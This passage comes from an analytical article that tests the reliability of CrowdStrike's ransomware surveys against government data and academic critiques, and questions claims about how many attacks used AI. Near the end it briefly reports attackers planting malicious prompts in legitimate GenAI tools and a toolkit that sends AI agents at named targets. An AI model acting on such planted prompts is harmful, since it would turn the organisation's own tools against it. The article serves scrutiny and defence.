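Coverage in Australia and New Zealand included regional figures that are not in the worldwide report, but also some mistakes. Cyber Daily reported that 49% of respondents there "agreed" that AI makes social engineering more convincing, when 49% had strongly agreed, which makes the region look sceptical next to the worldwide 87%. Hipolito presented average downtime costs of $2.5 million for the public sector, $1.5 million for healthcare and $1.3 million for financial services as Australian, but these figures cover all countries in CrowdStrike's report. Libatique's *Australia and New Zealand trail in ransomware recovery speed*, which cites Hipolito's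 outlet, repeated the mistake.

No large general news organisation seems to have covered the survey, and nobody seems to have published criticism of its figures. Security Boulevard named Vanson Bourne as the research firm, but the person it interviewed about the results was a CrowdStrike executive. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covered a different survey, in which 84% of victims said that criminals had used AI in the attacks on them. That figure is easy to confuse with CrowdStrike's 84%, which counts respondents who suspected AI was behind a rise in phishing or stolen credentials.

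## How much can the figures bear as evidence?

People cite the two surveys for three kinds of claim: what buyers want, what happened to their organisations, and what attackers did with AI. The answers get less reliable in that order. Respondents know their own preferences best, although they may not buy what they say they want. A security manager should also know whether ransomware hit the organisation and how long recovery took, but the answer depends on memory, frankness and what counts as an attack. Victims can see little of an attacker's use of AI.

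### Sampling error and panels

For a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n). That is about 3 percentage points for the 1,100 respondents in the ransomware survey and about 11 points for the 75 in Singapore. The formula accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that everyone in the population had a known chance of selection. Opt-in panels don't meet this assumption because their members chose to join, and a larger sample would not remove the resulting bias. The GenAI sample probably came from such a panel, and the ransomware sample may have.

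Some of the percentages for Singapore represent very few organisations. CrowdStrike contrasts the 58% there who had felt very well prepared with the 7% who recovered within 24 hours. With 75 respondents, 7% is at most five organisations. If the base is only organisations that suffered an attack, and Singapore's attack rate matched the overall 78%, it is four. Two or three more quick recoveries would have put Singapore level with Australia and New Zealand. Even in a random sample, five out of 75 would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 15%. That range is well below the UK's 35%, so a random sample of this size could show that organisations in Singapore recover more slowly than those in the UK, but it could not rank Singapore against Australia.

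Another problem with the worldwide figures is that American respondents make up 55% of the sample. If their answers shifted by ten percentage points, the global figure would move by more than five, while the same shift in Singapore would move it by less than one.

Some results are large enough to hold up even if the panel was considerably biased. In the 2024 survey, 80% of respondents preferred to get GenAI through a platform. If only half of all security professionals had that preference, they would have to have been four times as likely as the others to end up in the sample. That is possible in a panel of active technology buyers, but it would be a large distortion. The majority for platforms is probably real among people like those surveyed, provided the question was fair.

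### Agreement and the sponsor's influence

Acquiescence is the tendency of respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. It matters for items such as the one that produced the 76% figure, on whether attackers' use of AI makes it harder to prepare. A researcher can check for it by giving half the respondents the opposite statement. CrowdStrike has not published such a check.

In an older survey, at least a tenth of respondents seem to have contradicted themselves. According to CrowdStrike (2020), 73% believed that state-sponsored attacks would be the single biggest threat to organisations like theirs in 2021, but only 63% counted nation-states among the attackers most likely to cause concern. Anyone who gave the first answer should also have given the second. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, would explain the mismatch if the first question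 asked for agreement and the second offered a list. People may also skim lists and tick too few boxes.

In the same 2020 survey, 87% agreed that state-sponsored attacks were "far more common than people think", and 89% feared that international tensions would increase cyber threats. In 2025, 87% found AI-generated social engineering more convincing than older methods, and 87% expected deepfakes to become a major means of attack. Agreement was similarly high in both surveys, although the topics differed. This could reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements whatever they say, or security staff who worry about most threats. Acquiescence can't be confirmed without the questionnaires.

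CrowdStrike's influence as sponsor is easier to see in what it published than in what it asked. It left out comparison groups it must have had, such as victims who didn't pay, and strengthened several claims in its press releases. Its research firm describes the project as marketing, so CrowdStrike may also have favoured questions likely to produce useful answers, but that alone doesn't show that any question was slanted. There is also no evidence that respondents knew CrowdStrike was the sponsor and tried to please it.

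Other vendors also interpret their results in ways that suit their products. *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), from the email security vendor Proofpoint, criticises organisations for treating ransomware as "a malware problem" when attackers are "getting in through people". It found that 47% of incidents began with a malicious link, close to the 45% of ransomware victims in CrowdStrike's survey who named phishing as the way in. CrowdStrike used its figure in a report that recommends AI-powered endpoint protection. The similar percentages are mildly reassuring about the underlying answers, because they come from two research projects with different sponsors.

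The two companies' figures for data theft are much further apart. Proofpoint reports that 65% of respondents experienced some form of it, while CrowdStrike reports 93%. CrowdStrike's figure could be higher because it includes suspected thefts and covers only victims who paid.

### Did ransomware hit 78% of organisations?

The best available check on the 78% is a yearly survey commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. Interviewers contact a random sample of businesses, mostly by telephone. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 7% of large businesses and 1% of businesses of all sizes said that ransomware had targeted their devices in the previous 12 months. DSIT defines large businesses as those with 250 or more employees, the same threshold as in CrowdStrike's survey. The interviews took place between August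 and December 2025, soon after CrowdStrike's.

The 7% comes from only 155 large businesses, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate of roughly 4% to 12%. That still leaves an enormous gap, and several differences between the surveys could account for part of it:

- **Population.** CrowdStrike surveyed seven countries and included the public sector. DSIT covers only the UK and leaves out public bodies other than educational institutions.
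- **Respondents.** CrowdStrike's respondents had to claim a good understanding of their organisation's security. DSIT surveyed whoever had most responsibility for it, expert or not, and some of them may not have known about an attack.
- **Frankness.** DSIT warns that badly hit organisations may decline to take part, and that others may give answers that make them look good. Both would make its figure too low.
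- **Definition.** CrowdStrike's report doesn't define a ransomware attack, so respondents could have counted attempts that their software blocked.

The definition explains less than one might expect, because DSIT's question about targeted devices also covers attempts. DSIT's count of actual crimes is stricter and includes ransomware only where the attacker demanded a ransom. By that count, 6% of large businesses suffered a cyber crime other than phishing, a category that includes ransomware along with other crimes.

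CrowdStrike's own results suggest that many of the victims it surveyed suffered something milder than losing access to their systems. Only 48% of them reported that attackers had encrypted or blocked access to their data or systems. The rest could still have been genuine victims, because some criminals steal data without encrypting it. Counting only organisations that lost access lowers the rate from 78% to about 37% of all respondents (0.78 × 0.48), which is still five times DSIT's figure for large businesses.

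The difference in countries does not explain everything either. CrowdStrike reports that 47% of British victims had felt very well prepared and that 35% recovered within a day. If both percentages cover the same victims and are unweighted, at least 17 of the 100 British respondents must have reported an attack, because no smaller group could produce both figures. Probably many more did.

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) describes another source of error, which is that victims may be keener than other people to answer a survey about crime. In its example, half of all victims respond but only 10% of non-victims do. A true ransomware rate of about 41% would then appear as 78%. But to turn 7% into 78%, victims would have to be 47 times as likely to respond as non-victims, which is hard to believe. Some of CrowdStrike's respondents probably also defined an attack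 very loosely, or claimed one that their organisation had not had.

The same paper gives a reason for caution about DSIT's figures. When an event is rare, a few mistaken or dishonest answers can outnumber the genuine ones. Ransomware is rare in the government survey, where 7% of 155 businesses is about 11. However, such answers would mostly raise the rate, so they can't explain why it is so much lower than CrowdStrike's. For large British businesses, the true rate is likely to be much closer to 7% than to 78%.

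CrowdStrike's surveys don't form a trend either. In Vanson Bourne's *2020 Global Security Attitude Survey* (2020), 56% of respondents reported a ransomware attack in the past year, compared with 66% in Vanson Bourne's *Global Security Attitude Survey 2021* (2021). Each survey had 2,200 respondents from the same 13 countries, so the two can be compared, but with some caution, because the 2020 sample included IT professionals as well as decision-makers, while the 2021 sample consisted of senior decision-makers involved in security. The 2025 survey dropped six of those countries, including Japan, Italy and Spain, and took more than half its respondents from the US. The rise to 78% in 2025 could therefore come entirely from the change in who answered.

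DSIT, which has kept its method stable, found that ransomware affected 1% of businesses in the latest year and 3% in each of the two years before. It advises against comparing its results with those of the government's surveys from 2012 to 2015, because those surveys used a self-selecting online sample.

### Average losses

Florêncio and Herley mainly criticize estimates of financial losses. One bad answer can distort a percentage only so far, because each respondent counts once, but there is no limit to how far it can distort an average. They calculate that in a survey of 1,000 people, a single false claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to an estimate for the whole population. They cite a US government survey of identity theft in which including two rejected answers would have tripled the estimated total. Their colleague Adam Shostack had reached a similar conclusion about security surveys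 in a book, and in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2011) he argued only for "a small exception".

CrowdStrike reports that the average ransomware incident cost $1.7 million in downtime. About 858 respondents had suffered an attack. If one of them had typed $1 billion instead of $1 million, the average would have risen by almost $1.2 million. CrowdStrike may have prevented such errors by offering fixed ranges or removing extreme answers, but its report doesn't include a median or explain how it handled outliers. The sector averages come from fewer organisations, so one wrong answer would change them even more. DSIT stopped publishing average costs in 2026 because it no longer considered them robust.

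### How many attacks used AI?

Victims' answers about AI deserve the most caution. In an October 2026 survey by Semperis (2026), 84% of ransomware victims said criminals had used AI, which a CBS News headline reported as "84% of ransomware attacks". In the same survey, 44% said that attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems. That answer may be more trustworthy than the 84%, because an organisation can examine the logs of its own systems. Proofpoint writes that victims "confirmed" the effect of AI, but a respondent's opinion cannot confirm that.

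People can perceive a growing threat even when survey figures don't show one. In DSIT's in-depth interviews, some participants thought phishing had become easier for attackers and more common, but in its main survey the share of businesses reporting phishing fell from 42% to 38% over two years. Each business could still have received more phishing emails, and DSIT could not tell whether the perceived increase reflected more attacks or better monitoring. The same uncertainty applies to the increase that 84% of CrowdStrike's respondents reported.

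Studies of attackers rather than victims can also be badly wrong. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, examined 2,811 ransomware incidents from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that AI drove 80% of attacks. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at the security company Safe Security. They counted every attack by a group they considered an AI user as AI-driven, whether or not AI played a part in that attack. All 2,272 of their "AI" incidents came from eight groups. Taking LockBit alone off the list of AI users would cut the share from 81% to 52%.

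The evidence about the groups was thin too. For Akira, which accounted for 314 incidents, the paper cites a web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers. It also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both were 2017 worms that spread without AI.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont dismissed the paper's findings as almost complete nonsense and that another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked its methods. Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, said that companies that respond to incidents trace them to familiar causes such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices. His point is about how attackers get in, so it leaves open whether they use AI once inside. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral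 title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

CrowdStrike's telemetry and investigations capture some of that later activity, so its technical evidence is better than its survey on this question. In its announcement of the 2026 Global Threat Report, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group, Punk Spider, that used AI-generated scripts to steal credentials and erase evidence. The company also counted more than 90 organisations where attackers had put malicious prompts into legitimate GenAI tools. Other investigators could, in principle, check these specific observations.

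The headline figure is harder to interpret. In its subheading, CrowdStrike says that "AI-enabled attacks" rose 89% in 2025, but in the text it says that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their activity by 89%. If CrowdStrike counts everything these groups do, the figure has the same weakness as the MIT Sloan paper. It would also rise whenever CrowdStrike discovered that another busy group had used AI. The announcement gives no definition or starting number, so readers can't tell how many attacks were involved.

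CrowdStrike also reports that the average time criminals took to move from the first machine to others fell to 29 minutes, from about 48 the year before. Telemetry can measure that change well, but it doesn't establish that AI caused it. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the company's researchers found attackers mostly used AI to improve existing methods. They also found that one piece of malware with a built-in language model was not meaningfully more effective than traditional malware.

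In a television interview on 2 December 2026, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, made the larger claim that AI had assisted almost half of the attacks the company tracked in the previous month (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). This is the closest CrowdStrike has come to the figure its survey lacked. But Thoelcke's article doesn't explain what counts as assistance or how CrowdStrike detects it, and Kurtz was promoting the company's strong results in the same interview.

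The figures look alike but count different things:

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Who judged that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike survey, 2025 | 84% | Respondents who saw more phishing or credential theft that they suspected was AI-assisted | Respondents |
| Siegel and colleagues, 2025 (withdrawn) | 81% | Ransomware incidents by groups said to use AI | The authors, group by group |
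| CrowdStrike threat report, 2026 | Up 89% | Activity by "AI-enabled adversaries" | CrowdStrike's analysts |
| Proofpoint survey, 2026 | 65% | Victims who said AI made the attack more effective | Victims |
| Semperis survey, 2026 | 84% | Victims who said criminals used AI | Victims |
| Kurtz, December 2026 | Almost half | Attacks CrowdStrike tracked in one month | CrowdStrike |

If Kurtz's figure is roughly right, the victims in the Semperis survey may have overestimated AI's role. But both figures could be correct, since Kurtz was talking about cyberattacks in general and a victim may have suffered several ransomware attacks.

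### Justified fears

CrowdStrike's surveys have some strengths. The company discloses their sample sizes, dates and research firms, whereas Kurtz's figure came with much less detail. Surveys can also reach organisations that aren't CrowdStrike customers, which the company's telemetry mostly can't. CrowdStrike's survey design can also produce an attack rate. Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026) can't, because all 2,158 IT and security leaders it surveyed came from organisations that had been victims.

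Later evidence also supports the respondents' concern about AI. Kurtz described a toolkit, available in thousands of versions, that lets a user name a target in plain language and then sends AI agents to attack it. He has an interest in selling defences, but the respondents who said in the summer of 2025 that AI was making it harder to prepare were probably right.

That doesn't make the 76% a measurement of the threat. The same later events would have proved the respondents right if 55% or 95% had agreed, so those events can't show that 76% was the correct figure for anything. Similarly, if deepfakes become a major part of ransomware attacks in 2027, the 87% who expected this will have been right, but their answers still won't show how many attacks used deepfakes in 2025.
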